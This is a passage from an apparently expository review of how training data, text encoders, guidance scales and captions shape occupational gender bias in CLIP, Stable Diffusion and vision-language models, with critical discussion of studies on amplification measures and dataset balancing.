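The training loss has no term that separates useful associations from stereotypes. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between images and texts, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If gender helps the model narrow down which caption belongs to a picture, using gender lowers the loss.

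### How a diffusion model fills in a missing gender

The prompt "a photo of a plumber" doesn't specify a gender, but a clear picture of a person usually suggests one. A diffusion model determines the apparent gender gradually. At first the picture is almost all noise, and the network's best estimate of the result is a blurred average of many possible plumbers. As the noise decreases, chance features shift the estimate towards a man or a woman, and later steps add matching detail.

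In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied when bias takes effect during image generation, using pictures of digits, most of which had a background colour assigned to that digit. They added fresh noise at different stages of generation. Noise at the very beginning or end had almost no effect on how often a digit appeared with its usual colour, which suggests that the colour is determined in between.

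A perfectly trained model that sampled faithfully would reproduce the gender split for each occupation in its training data. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "a photo of a plumber" showed men, about 70% of the pictures it generated for that prompt would too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested this with digits standing for occupations and two colours standing for genders. In the training set, the share of red images ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. Without extra steering towards the prompt, the shares in the generated images were about 2 percentage points from the training shares.

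### Guidance

In practice, most image generators use guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely at the cost of variety. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

The guidance scale w is 1 when guidance is off. Kim and colleagues list defaults of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the newer FLUX.2.

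If gender were the only thing that varied between pictures, guidance would aim for

log-odds of a man = log-odds with an empty prompt + w × (log-odds with the prompt − log-odds with an empty prompt)

In the plumber example, the difference in brackets is 2.0, as it is for CLIP. The model would produce 90% men at w = 1 and 98.5% at w = 2. Real pictures vary in many other ways, and guided sampling doesn't hit this target exactly, so the shift is usually much smaller than the formula predicts.

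Guidance often increases the share of the more common gender, but its direction depends on how the occupation compares with the empty prompt. If an empty prompt gives 61% women and an occupation gives 55%, guidance pushes the occupation towards men, even though women are the majority. At w = 4, the formula gives 37% women.

This seems to happen in real generators. Kim and colleagues compared pictures generated at low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, with four prompt wordings for each. They took the majority gender in each occupation from US labour statistics.

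| Effect of raising the guidance scale | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for mostly male jobs that gained men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Prompts for mostly female jobs that gained women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Share of women at which the direction changes | 61% | 63% |

The last row suggests that both models lean towards women when the prompt is empty. To test whether this causes the asymmetry, the team shifted the empty prompt towards men. The turning points moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female amplification shrank. Since the models stayed the same, this is good evidence that guidance produces part of the asymmetry.

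Nobody outside the companies knows why the empty prompts lean towards women, because the training data aren't public. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have rebalanced the data or the training objective. If so, increasing the share of women overall could also have made guidance push more occupations towards men. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which learned from LAION, the turning point is below 50% women, as expected from a dataset with more men.

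The number of denoising steps also affects gender bias. When Roos and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps. They did not compare this with the share in LAION, so the result does not show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data.

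The researchers also tested smaller models for which they knew the share of each kind of picture in the training data. The same model could reduce or amplify a bias depending on the settings. They suggest that taking only a few steps introduces numerical errors, which allow rarer kinds of picture to appear, and they argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model learned. A figure for a model's bias amplification therefore means little without the guidance scale and the number of steps.

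### Bias from the text encoder

A diffusion model also depends on a text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, so associations in CLIP's private training data, as well as those in LAION, can affect the images it generates.

Wang and Specia (2024) found in *MoESD* that gender bias was already present in a text encoder. *LightFair* (2025) links such bias to the generated pictures. In its tests, the encoded prompt for "CEO" was closer to pictures of men than of women, and the reverse was true for "nurse". Across 80 occupations, with 500 generated pictures each, those with a larger difference between the two distances tended to have a more unequal mix of women and men.

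*LightFair* also reports that the image-generating network amplifies the text encoder's bias. This is less certain, because the study covers only six occupations and compares similarities between texts with similarities between pictures, which may not be on the same scale. More convincingly, retraining only the text encoder made the pictures less biased.

The correlation across occupations can't show whether the bias comes from the text encoder or the training pictures, since both may reflect the same stereotypes from the web. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) isolated the encoder's effect in *Bias Begets Bias* by training a small diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, while keeping biased prompt encodings in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" to "man". The model still produced mostly female nurses and mostly male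 philosophers, but a roughly even mix for "person".

A perfect model would not have shown this bias, because it could learn the correct mix of pictures for each prompt, however close the prompts' encodings were. Real networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. Kuchlous and colleagues prove that if the encoding of "nurse" is close enough to that of "woman nurse", and the model's output changes only gradually with the encoding, the two prompts must produce nearly the same mix of pictures. They acknowledge that the encodings would have to be extremely close. The experiment shows that a text encoder can introduce bias even when the training pictures are balanced, but it does not show how much of Stable Diffusion's bias comes from the encoder.

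### Chat models that read images

A chat model that can read images usually combines an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, with a language model. The encoder turns the image into "visual tokens", each a list of numbers representing a small patch of the image, and a connector converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it may link nurses with women before it receives any images. Further training on images and human feedback can strengthen or hide such associations.

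In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) studied what four vision-language models do when a picture doesn't reveal gender. They used an image generator to make over 800 pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, and a person checked each one for visible signs of gender. When asked what the worker was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned it, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male.

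The team then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" Most answers were "male", even for many jobs held mostly by women.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88–98% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
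| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

The researchers compared the models' visual tokens with equal numbers of male and female words, such as "father" and "mother". They counted a token as leaning female if most of the words closest to it were female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the tokens leaned female in the middle layers of the network, but this signal collapsed towards the last layer, and the models mostly answered "male". For firefighters and construction workers, the male signal lasted to the last layer. The researchers found no occupation with a male signal inside the model but mostly "female" answers.

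The internal gender signal affects the model's answers. When researchers removed a gender-related component from the visual tokens in one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, the share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Each figure comes from only 20 pictures, but adding a female component raised the share, while adding a random one did not.

The reason for the collapse is less clear. Training on human feedback probably didn't create it, since a version of Qwen2-VL without that training showed a milder form of the same pattern. When the model was given only the names of female-stereotyped jobs, without a picture, its female signal grew towards the last layer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the associations come from the image encoder, not the language model. But the collapse happens while the language model processes the visual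 tokens, so the language model could still be causing it.

The pictures may also have contributed to the male answers. An image generator could give a faceless figure a typically male build that the annotator missed. The team repeated the test with real photographs and got similar results, but the repeat covered only construction workers and medical staff, with ten pictures per condition.

### Do the image layers or the language layers carry the bias?

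In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed eight models photographs of people whose gender annotators had labelled, and asked questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" They then swapped "male" and "female" in the question. While a model processed the swapped question, they replaced part of the activity in one layer with activity from the original question and measured how much the answer changed. A large change means that the answer is sensitive to that layer.

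The language layers were generally the most sensitive. In one version of LLaVA, replacing activity in the last language layer accounted for 65% of the effect of swapping the gender word, compared with about 35% for the image layers. The pattern varied between models and questions. In InstructBLIP, the image layers had almost no influence when the question named an occupation, but had the most influence when it did not.

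This doesn't show that language data cause more of the bias than image data. The researchers changed a word in the question but not the photograph, so the language layers should respond most. LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question, so its activity should be identical in both runs and replacing it should change nothing. That makes the 35% hard to explain.

Zhao and colleagues say their method shows where a replacement changes the answer, not how the bias arises. When they weakened six layers of one model, the changes in its bias score correlated only weakly (0.33) with their sensitivity measure. Their findings don't contradict those of Marin-Llobet and colleagues, who kept the question the same and varied the pictures.

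Image data are one of several causes of gender bias in current multimodal systems, and their importance depends on the type of model. CLIP learns its associations from image-text pairs alone, so its training data are the obvious place to look for the source of its bias. A diffusion model also has a text encoder, which may have been trained on other data, and uses guidance, which can enlarge a small difference. Chat models also learn bias from text without images. This may partly explain why simple co-occurrence counts in LAION-400M predict much, but not all, of the gender bias that Girrbach and colleagues measured in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

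## How far training data predict a model's bias

If models learn gender associations from image-text pairs, models trained on a dataset should link women most strongly with the words that most often accompany pictures of women in it. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on thousands of words, using their gender labels for LAION-400M. Earlier studies had no gender labels for a whole dataset, and many compared models with stand-ins for the training data, such as US labour statistics.

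### The transfer test

The team took words from two lists. The first contains social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from Guilbeault and colleagues' study of Google Images. The second, So-B-IT, has 405 words under nine headings, such as "Appearance" and "Healthcare". The team dropped words that were missing from WordNet or appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 categories from the first list and 356 from the second.

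For each word, they collected the pictures whose alt text contained it and kept those that showed only women or only men:

dataset bias = pictures of women only / (pictures of women only + pictures of men only)

CLIP produces similarity scores, not pictures, so its bias needs a different measure. The team compared each word with a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men:

CLIP bias = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

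For example, if a word has a mean similarity of 0.21 to the pictures of women and 0.19 to the pictures of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02, its CLIP bias is 1. The team repeated the test with pictures from LAION-400M and PHASE, and with a set of synthetic faces called CausalFace.

The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "A picture of a sailor" and measured the share of women in the results. They planned to generate 100 images for each of 3,710 words with each of two versions, 1.1 and 1.4, or 742,000 images. They counted an image only if it showed exactly one person and a vision-language model could label that person as female or male. They kept generating until they had 100 usable images for a word or had made 500.

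They then fitted a straight line to predict a model's bias from the dataset's bias, and measured the fit by R², which runs from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect). For the first list, R² for CLIP was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with the other two sets. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for 1.4. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for So-B-IT, probably because many of its words are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

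### What "60–70% of bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage refers to variation between categories:

R² = 1 − (variance of the line's errors) / (variance of the model's bias across categories)

An R² of 0.64 means that the line's squared errors are 64% smaller than those from guessing the average for every category. A typical error is still 60% as large, because √0.36 = 0.6. If the share of women had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across categories (an invented figure), the line's typical error would be 18 points. Co-occurrence is therefore a good guide to which categories lean towards women, but not to the exact share of women in any one job.

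The figure doesn't mean that 64% of the stereotyped pictures come from the training data or that balancing the data would remove 64% of the skew. It also doesn't measure harm, because an error about "homeowner" counts as much as one about "surgeon".

R² can be high even when a model amplifies the skew in its training data. Suppose women are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the people pictured in four jobs. A model that generates 5%, 35%, 65% and 95% women amplifies the skew in all four, but a straight line still fits the relationship between the two sets of percentages perfectly, so R² is 1. The fit would also be perfect if the model's share of women were 10 percentage points below the data's in every job.

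The team thinks the relationship in Stable Diffusion follows an S-shaped curve, with the model pushing gender shares towards the extremes. For many categories, the data showed mostly women but the model generated mostly men. Neither pattern is visible in a single R² figure. Allowing the line to curve raised R² by only one to three points, so the curve explains little of the remaining variation.

CLIP's bias also grew faster than linearly for the most male categories. This fits the ideal score for CLIP's training, which depends on the log-odds of each gender. Going from 50% to 60% men adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. But categories with equal numbers of women and men tended to lean male in CLIP, whereas the ideal score predicts a slight lean towards women. The measure's zero point may be off, because any other difference between the two sets of test pictures,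 such as how closely they show the face, can change the average similarity.

Some of the unexplained variation is noise. With 100 generated images, the standard error of a share is at most 5 points. If the shares had a standard deviation of 30 points, that error would account for only about 3% of the variance. Shares measured in the dataset can be noisier, because a word that appears in 100 captions might have only 20 usable pictures. Some captions also use the word in another sense.

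Other features of the test probably raise R². Guilbeault and colleagues' list includes words that specify a gender, such as "chairwoman", which are easy to predict. The labels for the dataset and the model are also not fully independent, because InternVL3 labelled the people in Stable Diffusion's images and helped to label LAION-400M. If both sets of labels contain the same stereotyped errors, the dataset's and the model's biases will seem more similar than they are.

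The line fits much less well within narrow groups of words. For 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between bias in the data and bias in CLIP was positive but low. The team attributes this to the small number of words, but a lack of variation seems at least as likely a reason, since every crime word except "felony" leaned male in both the data and the model. A set of similar jobs, such as the building trades, could have the same problem.

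### Other explanations for the match

Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 learned from subsets of LAION-5B, not from LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to contain similar concepts, which is reasonable because both consist of web images with alt text. But the test compares Stable Diffusion with a dataset similar to its training data, so it can't show that the specific images in LAION-400M caused the model's bias.

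There is some evidence that one dataset can predict the bias of a model trained on another. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested CLIP on a gender-balanced part of COCO. The gap in its accuracy between images of women and men correlated with how strongly each gender was associated with the surroundings pictured. The paper concludes that COCO and LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, share similar associations. If so, a correlation between a dataset's bias and a model's may reflect a culture that shaped both the dataset and whatever else the model learned from.

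The workforce is an obvious candidate for such a common source. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared men's share of generated images with their share of the workforce in about 75 professions. The correlation was 0.87 with US statistics (R² = 0.76) and 0.89 with global ones (R² = 0.79).

Those figures are higher than the 0.64 for co-occurrence in LAION, but the comparison isn't fair. The study appears to average several generators, which reduces the effect of each one's quirks. It also groups its professions by gender stereotype, and a sample with many strongly male and strongly female jobs tends to produce a high correlation. The LAION figure covers thousands of categories, including many vague ones.

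Labour statistics predict the bias of other models less well. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) ranked 40 occupations by the share of their US workers who are women and by the gender bias that chat models able to read images showed for each occupation. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.7 for the InternVL2 and Bunny model families but lower for others, such as LLaVA-1.5.

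*VisoGender* (2023) found no significant correlation between the share of men in a job and how accurately the models CLIP and BLIP-2 matched pronouns to the people pictured. That test measures accuracy, though, and a model that associates a job with men can still correctly identify a woman pictured in that job.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) shows why a correlation with the workforce can mislead. It compared two image generators with Finnish labour statistics.

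| Occupations in Finland | Women in Ideogram's images | Women in DALL·E 3's images |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| More than 90% men | 7.6% | 1.8% |

The workforce predicts the order of the groups for both generators almost perfectly, but it predicts the actual share of women only for Ideogram.

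Another study of DALL·E 3, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025), found a different order. With prompts that did not mention gender, women were 70% of the chief executives, 60% of the software engineers and only 30% of the nurses. Each figure comes from only ten images, but chance would be unlikely to produce seven female chief executives if the true share were close to zero. The two studies more likely used different prompts or different versions of the service. A company can also rewrite a user's prompt before the generator processes it, in which case neither the training data nor the gender balance of the workforce will reliably predict what users see.

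*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with the US workforce in 20 occupations. The models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, and the largest gaps were in jobs with nearly equal numbers of women and men. This result would occur if the share of women in the images followed an S-shaped curve, shifted towards men, as the share in the workforce increased. A job with 50% women lies on the steep part of the curve and might have only 10% women in the images, while a job with 5% women can be underrepresented by at most 5 points.

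A model can learn about the workforce only through data, so its bias can still come from training data even though labour statistics predict it well. Those statistics don't show which data are responsible, because LAION's pictures and the text encoder's private training data may both reflect the workforce. The most informative jobs are those in which LAION's pictures differ sharply from the workforce. If a model's output matches LAION's pictures in those jobs, the evidence that the pictures caused its bias is much stronger, though only retraining on altered data would test this directly.

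### How researchers measured amplification

Zhao and colleagues introduced their measure in 2017 and found that, across 212 activities, the majority gender's share was on average 5.0 percentage points higher in a recognition model's predictions than in its training pictures. For 66 kinds of object in COCO, the average increase was 3.6 points. The increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities that were already at least 70% one gender. Fewer than half of all activities showed any amplification. In one extreme case, men were 40% of the people serving in the training pictures but 12% in the predictions.

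A recognition model can amplify the bias in its training data by always choosing the most likely label. Suppose 70% of the cooks in the training pictures are women, and the model has to label cooks whose gender is hard to see. "Woman" is the guess most likely to be right for each of them, so a model that always makes its best guess will label them all as women. An image generator doesn't have this reason to amplify bias, because it can draw women 70% of the time instead of picking one best answer.

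Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several flaws in the 2017 measure. For example, it does not account for how many men and women the dataset contains overall. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens in COCO, so the measure counted ovens as associated with men. But COCO had about two and a half times as many men as women, so ovens appeared with women more often than women's share of the dataset would predict. The model linked ovens with women even more strongly, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias of 10 points.

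The older measure also combines two kinds of error. For a woman pictured with or without a keyboard, they are

object to gender = P(model predicts woman | keyboard) − P(woman | keyboard)

gender to object = P(model predicts keyboard | woman) − P(keyboard | woman)

The 2017 study found that the model strengthened the link between keyboards and men. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the two directions of this link, they found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but too many men in pictures with keyboards. The problem was therefore in how the model recognised gender, not keyboards. *DPA* (2024), a later measure, also separates the two directions.

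Most of the amplification in COCO depended on the model's decision threshold. The model labelled 75.6% of the pictures as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold to match the true figure, average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. The more complicated correction in the original study had reduced it only to 2.1.

They also found that a recognition model relies more on context when less of the person is visible. Covering the people in COCO's pictures raised object-to-gender amplification from 0.027 to 0.049. Similarly, a generator given the prompt "a photo of a mechanic" has only the job as a clue to gender.

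When a task has no correct answer, whether a model counts as amplifying bias can depend on the baseline. Two researchers tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences linking occupations with pronouns. They compared the same predictions with three baselines.

| Baseline | Amplification from occupation to pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Co-occurrence in English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
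| US workforce, 2016 | −0.125 |

The model amplifies bias compared with equal use of the pronouns, but reduces it compared with the workforce. Compared with English Wikipedia, it amplifies bias only slightly. Wikipedia is the closest of the three baselines to what the model learned from, because it was part of the training text. A prompt for an image generator has no single correct gender either, so whether the generator appears to amplify bias also depends on the baseline.

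### Captions that mention gender

A model that learns to fit its training data should reproduce the gender proportions in the data, yet Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate them. Seshadri and colleagues call this a paradox in the title of their study, which compared training and generated images for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they took 500 random LAION images whose captions mentioned the job, and generated 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average amplification was 12.57 percentage points.

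Much of this came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but 30% of the male ones.

To see the effect, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of women and 800 of men. Captions that don't mention gender accompany 32% of the women's pictures and 70% of the men's:

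women: 200 × 0.32 = 64

men: 800 × 0.70 = 560

Women are 20% of all the mechanics pictured in the dataset, but only 64 of the 624 (about 10%) whose captions don't mention gender. A model that perfectly copied the pictures with those captions would generate about 10% women for the prompt "a photo of a mechanic". Compared with the whole dataset, the model would seem to amplify the bias by about 10 percentage points, even though it had added no bias of its own.

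The same mismatch explains the team's engineer example. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender but only 10% of the rest. In their survey, Smith and colleagues still cite the drop from 25% women in the training data to 10% in the output as an example of amplification, without mentioning the captions.

The same word can also refer to different things in captions and in images generated from prompts. "President" in a random caption might refer to the head of a company or a basketball club, but Stable Diffusion usually draws a national leader. The team therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, and measured amplification again.

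| Training pictures used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

With both corrections, about a third of the original amplification remains in version 1.4. The amount depends heavily on the prompt, with 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the remaining amplification was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

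Finally, the team used the training captions as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.68 points. The figure is this low partly because most of the captions state the person's gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. This is a fairer test, though even these captions can contain hints, such as "muscular bearded".

These results are good evidence that most of the apparent amplification in early versions of Stable Diffusion came from how the training data and output were compared. But they may understate how much bias the model adds, because Seshadri and colleagues left out jobs in which the majority gender changed between the data and the output. Girrbach and colleagues found many categories that were mostly women in the data and mostly men in the output. The remaining amplification could also come from the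 text encoder, as the team acknowledges, or from guidance.

The distinction matters more to developers than to users. A user who asks for a picture of an engineer gets a woman 10% of the time either way. But if the captions are responsible, a developer could change what the model learns by rewriting them, without adding any pictures of women.

The mismatch could also affect the transfer test. Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption with the word "mechanic", including those that said "female mechanic". In the example above, this raises women's share from 10% to 20%. For a job with mostly women, it would raise men's share instead. In both cases, the dataset would look more balanced than the captions that resemble the prompts, making the model's output look more extreme by comparison. Part of the S-shaped curve may therefore come from captions that mention gender, and leaving them out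 might improve the fit.

### Indirect associations

The transfer test counts only direct co-occurrence, such as the word "dentist" appearing with a picture of a woman. Girrbach and colleagues think including indirect links is the most promising way to improve their predictions. A word that seldom appears with pictures of people can still gain a gender association from other words that often appear beside it.

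*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found that three of five newer generators produced mostly female dentists, although about 40% of US dentists are women. More than 90% of dental hygienists and dental assistants are women, and they work in the same rooms as dentists, with the same equipment. The models may have transferred the gender of hygienists and assistants to dentists. But the training pictures could also show a higher share of female dentists than the workforce has, and the study had no training data to check this against.

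Indirect associations can also be visual. In Marin-Llobet and colleagues' experiments on faceless workers, changing one colour in the picture shifted a model's internal gender signal about as much as changing the type of occupation. The team suggests that pink often appears in settings associated with women, a pattern that counting job titles in alt text would not reveal.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) measured a similar effect in language models, using 124 stereotypically gendered concepts. The models had to predict a person's gender from either a direct prompt, such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", or an indirect one, such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". On average, the indirect mention had 81% of the effect of the direct one, although walking past a shop reveals almost nothing about a person.

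This study shows that models apply gender associations where they are barely relevant, but not that they learned the associations indirectly, since cosmetics and women appear together directly in plenty of text. It also used no images. A study of image generators could use the same design, for example by comparing results for the prompts "a person working as a nurse" and "a person walking past a nurse".

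### Tracing outputs to training pictures

Another approach, called training data attribution, traces a generated picture back to the training pictures that influenced it. In principle, this could identify which pictures make a model draw a mechanic as a man. According to *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), most current methods estimate how a training picture affects the model's training loss, which is not the same as how it affects what the model draws. Current methods can also take almost as much computation as training the model. The paper proposes a measure based on the model's output instead, and trains a second network to estimate it with less computation.

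One picture probably has too little influence on gender bias to matter. If a model learned from 10,000 pictures of mechanics and copied their proportions, removing one would change the share of men by about a hundredth of a percentage point at most. Methods that measure the influence of a whole group of pictures are more suitable. *GUDA* (2026) does this by making a trained model "unlearn" the group instead of retraining it from scratch without those pictures.

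Researchers could apply the method to gender by comparing the images of mechanics a model generates before and after it unlearns all pictures captioned "female mechanic", or all those from stock photo agencies. *GUDA* tests the method only on artistic styles and kinds of object, and warns that using it for demographic groups would require careful thought about fairness. Unlearning also may not remove everything a model learned from the pictures, so they could still influence the images it generates afterward.

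Researchers are also comparing the bias of language models with their training data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines about 2.1 million instruction-and-response pairs used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open language model. It labels the gender associated with every mention of 15 occupations to see whether these statistics account for the fine-tuned model's bias. Similar counts for the text used to train an image generator's text encoder could help separate the encoder's contribution to bias from that of the images, but OpenAI has not released the training data for the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

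## What happens when the training data are changed

A model's bias can match the bias in its training data without the data being the cause. Stronger evidence comes from training two models that differ only in their data, with the same design, training length and bias test. Any difference in bias beyond the usual variation between training runs must then come from the data.

OpenAI's two copies of the image generator GLIDE differ only in their training data. But training is expensive, so many researchers instead compare models that other people have already trained, which often differ in several ways at once.

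Bias that remains after the training data are corrected can still come from the data. If a model trained on equal numbers of male and female nurses still links nursing with women, it may have learned this from some other feature of the pictures that nobody balanced.

### Balancing CLIP's training data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models on WebLI, Google's collection of web images with alt text. They trained each CLIP model on a billion image-text pairs, and trained three models for every setting to separate real effects from chance.

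Their balancing algorithm gives each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of staying in the dataset. For each gender and occupation, the weights must come close to meeting two conditions:

average of q × (s − π) = 0

average of q × (s − π) × y = 0

Here s is 1 if the pair has the label for that gender and 0 otherwise, y is defined the same way for the occupation, and π is the gender's target share. The first condition corrects overall representation by making the gender's share of the whole dataset equal to π. The second corrects associations by making the gender's share within the occupation equal to π.

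Suppose there are 100 pictures of plumbers, each showing one person, and 90 show men. If the target is equal numbers of men and women, keeping all the pictures of women and one in nine of the pictures of men leaves ten of each. This discards 80% of the plumber pictures, but balancing WebLI required removing only about 10% of the dataset, presumably because most web pictures don't show anyone in a listed occupation.

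The labels came from an image classifier and a word search of the text. The team balanced the two sets of labels separately, because merging them can hide a bias in the pictures or the text alone. In one version of the data, they also removed correlations between gender and "proxies", such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise, CLIP might still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

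To test overall representation, the team measured whether CLIP favoured the word "man" or "woman" for 8,000 varied images from ImageNet. Balancing the data reduced the gap between the two words, and including proxies reduced it further. Training for longer on the original data had little effect.

The measure of association was how much more strongly CLIP linked each occupation to photographs of one gender. Balancing the data reduced these associations too, but they were worse when the balancing included proxies than when it didn't. This is probably because the algorithm can't meet so many conditions at once, so it meets the ones about occupations less well.

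The two corrections also differ in how long they last. The team switched between balanced and original data after either 10% or 90% of training. Overall representation depended mostly on whichever data came last, even if that was only the final 10%. A developer can therefore correct representation late in training, but more training on unbalanced data can quickly undo the correction. Associations changed gradually, depending on how much of the training used balanced data, not on when it was used. The team recommends using balanced data from the start.

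They also tested SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples after removing pairs whose text fitted the image poorly. They gave the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table shows the percentage-point difference between how often the model chose each gender for the most biased occupation.

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
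|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, this fell to 65%. Across the three tests, balancing removed 12% to 28% of the difference.

This shows that the data cause part of the bias, though their share may be larger than 12% to 28%. With perfectly balanced data, CLIP's ideal score for an occupation would be the same for women and men. Label errors, related words that the team did not balance and unlabelled features of the pictures could each account for some of the remaining bias. The balanced SigLIP data also included proxies, which had weakened the correction of associations in the CLIP models.

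After balancing, the CLIP models were better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs with captions. The algorithm had removed pictures of people, who are rare in most classification tests but appear in over 40% of the pictures in COCO, the dataset the team used to test matching. The models could tell women from men about as well as before.

With SigLIP and the better-matched data, accuracy was slightly higher after balancing on every reported test. For example, the correct COCO caption was among the model's top five choices for 87.1% of images, up from 86.0%. The team seems to have trained only one SigLIP model on each version of the data, so the gains could be due to chance, but there is no sign that balancing must reduce accuracy.

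### Why equal counts are not enough

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested models that recognise objects in COCO or activities in imSitu, a dataset of pictures of people doing things such as cooking. They removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men, then retrained the models.

To measure bias, the researchers trained a second network to guess the gender of the person in a picture without seeing the picture. This network received either the picture's correct labels, such as "plate" and "fork", or the recognition model's output. They used equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

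| Dataset | Pictures of men | Pictures of women | Correct guesses from the labels | Correct guesses from the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 54.0% | 74.8% |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' output still revealed it. Wang and colleagues think unlabelled features are the cause. For instance, a dataset could have equal numbers of women and men cooking, with children in many of the cooking pictures. A model might then treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will give women higher scores for cooking. Meister and colleagues' results for pose, colour and surroundings fit this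 explanation.

The team concludes that balancing the training data did not reduce bias amplification, which they define as how much more the model's output reveals about gender than labels with a similar number of random errors. That conclusion is probably too strong. The network used to guess gender received the labels as yes or no but the model's output as numerical scores, and a score of 0.9 or 0.6 contains more information than a "yes". Some of the difference may therefore come from the format.

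The models had also been pretrained on ImageNet pictures, which the team did not balance. The test shows only that the models' scores differed between women and men, not that the models made stereotyped mistakes.

Balancing reduced the guessing network's advantage over chance by about a third in COCO but by only 8% in imSitu. It also removed 73% of COCO's pictures and lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, from 53.8 to 42.9.

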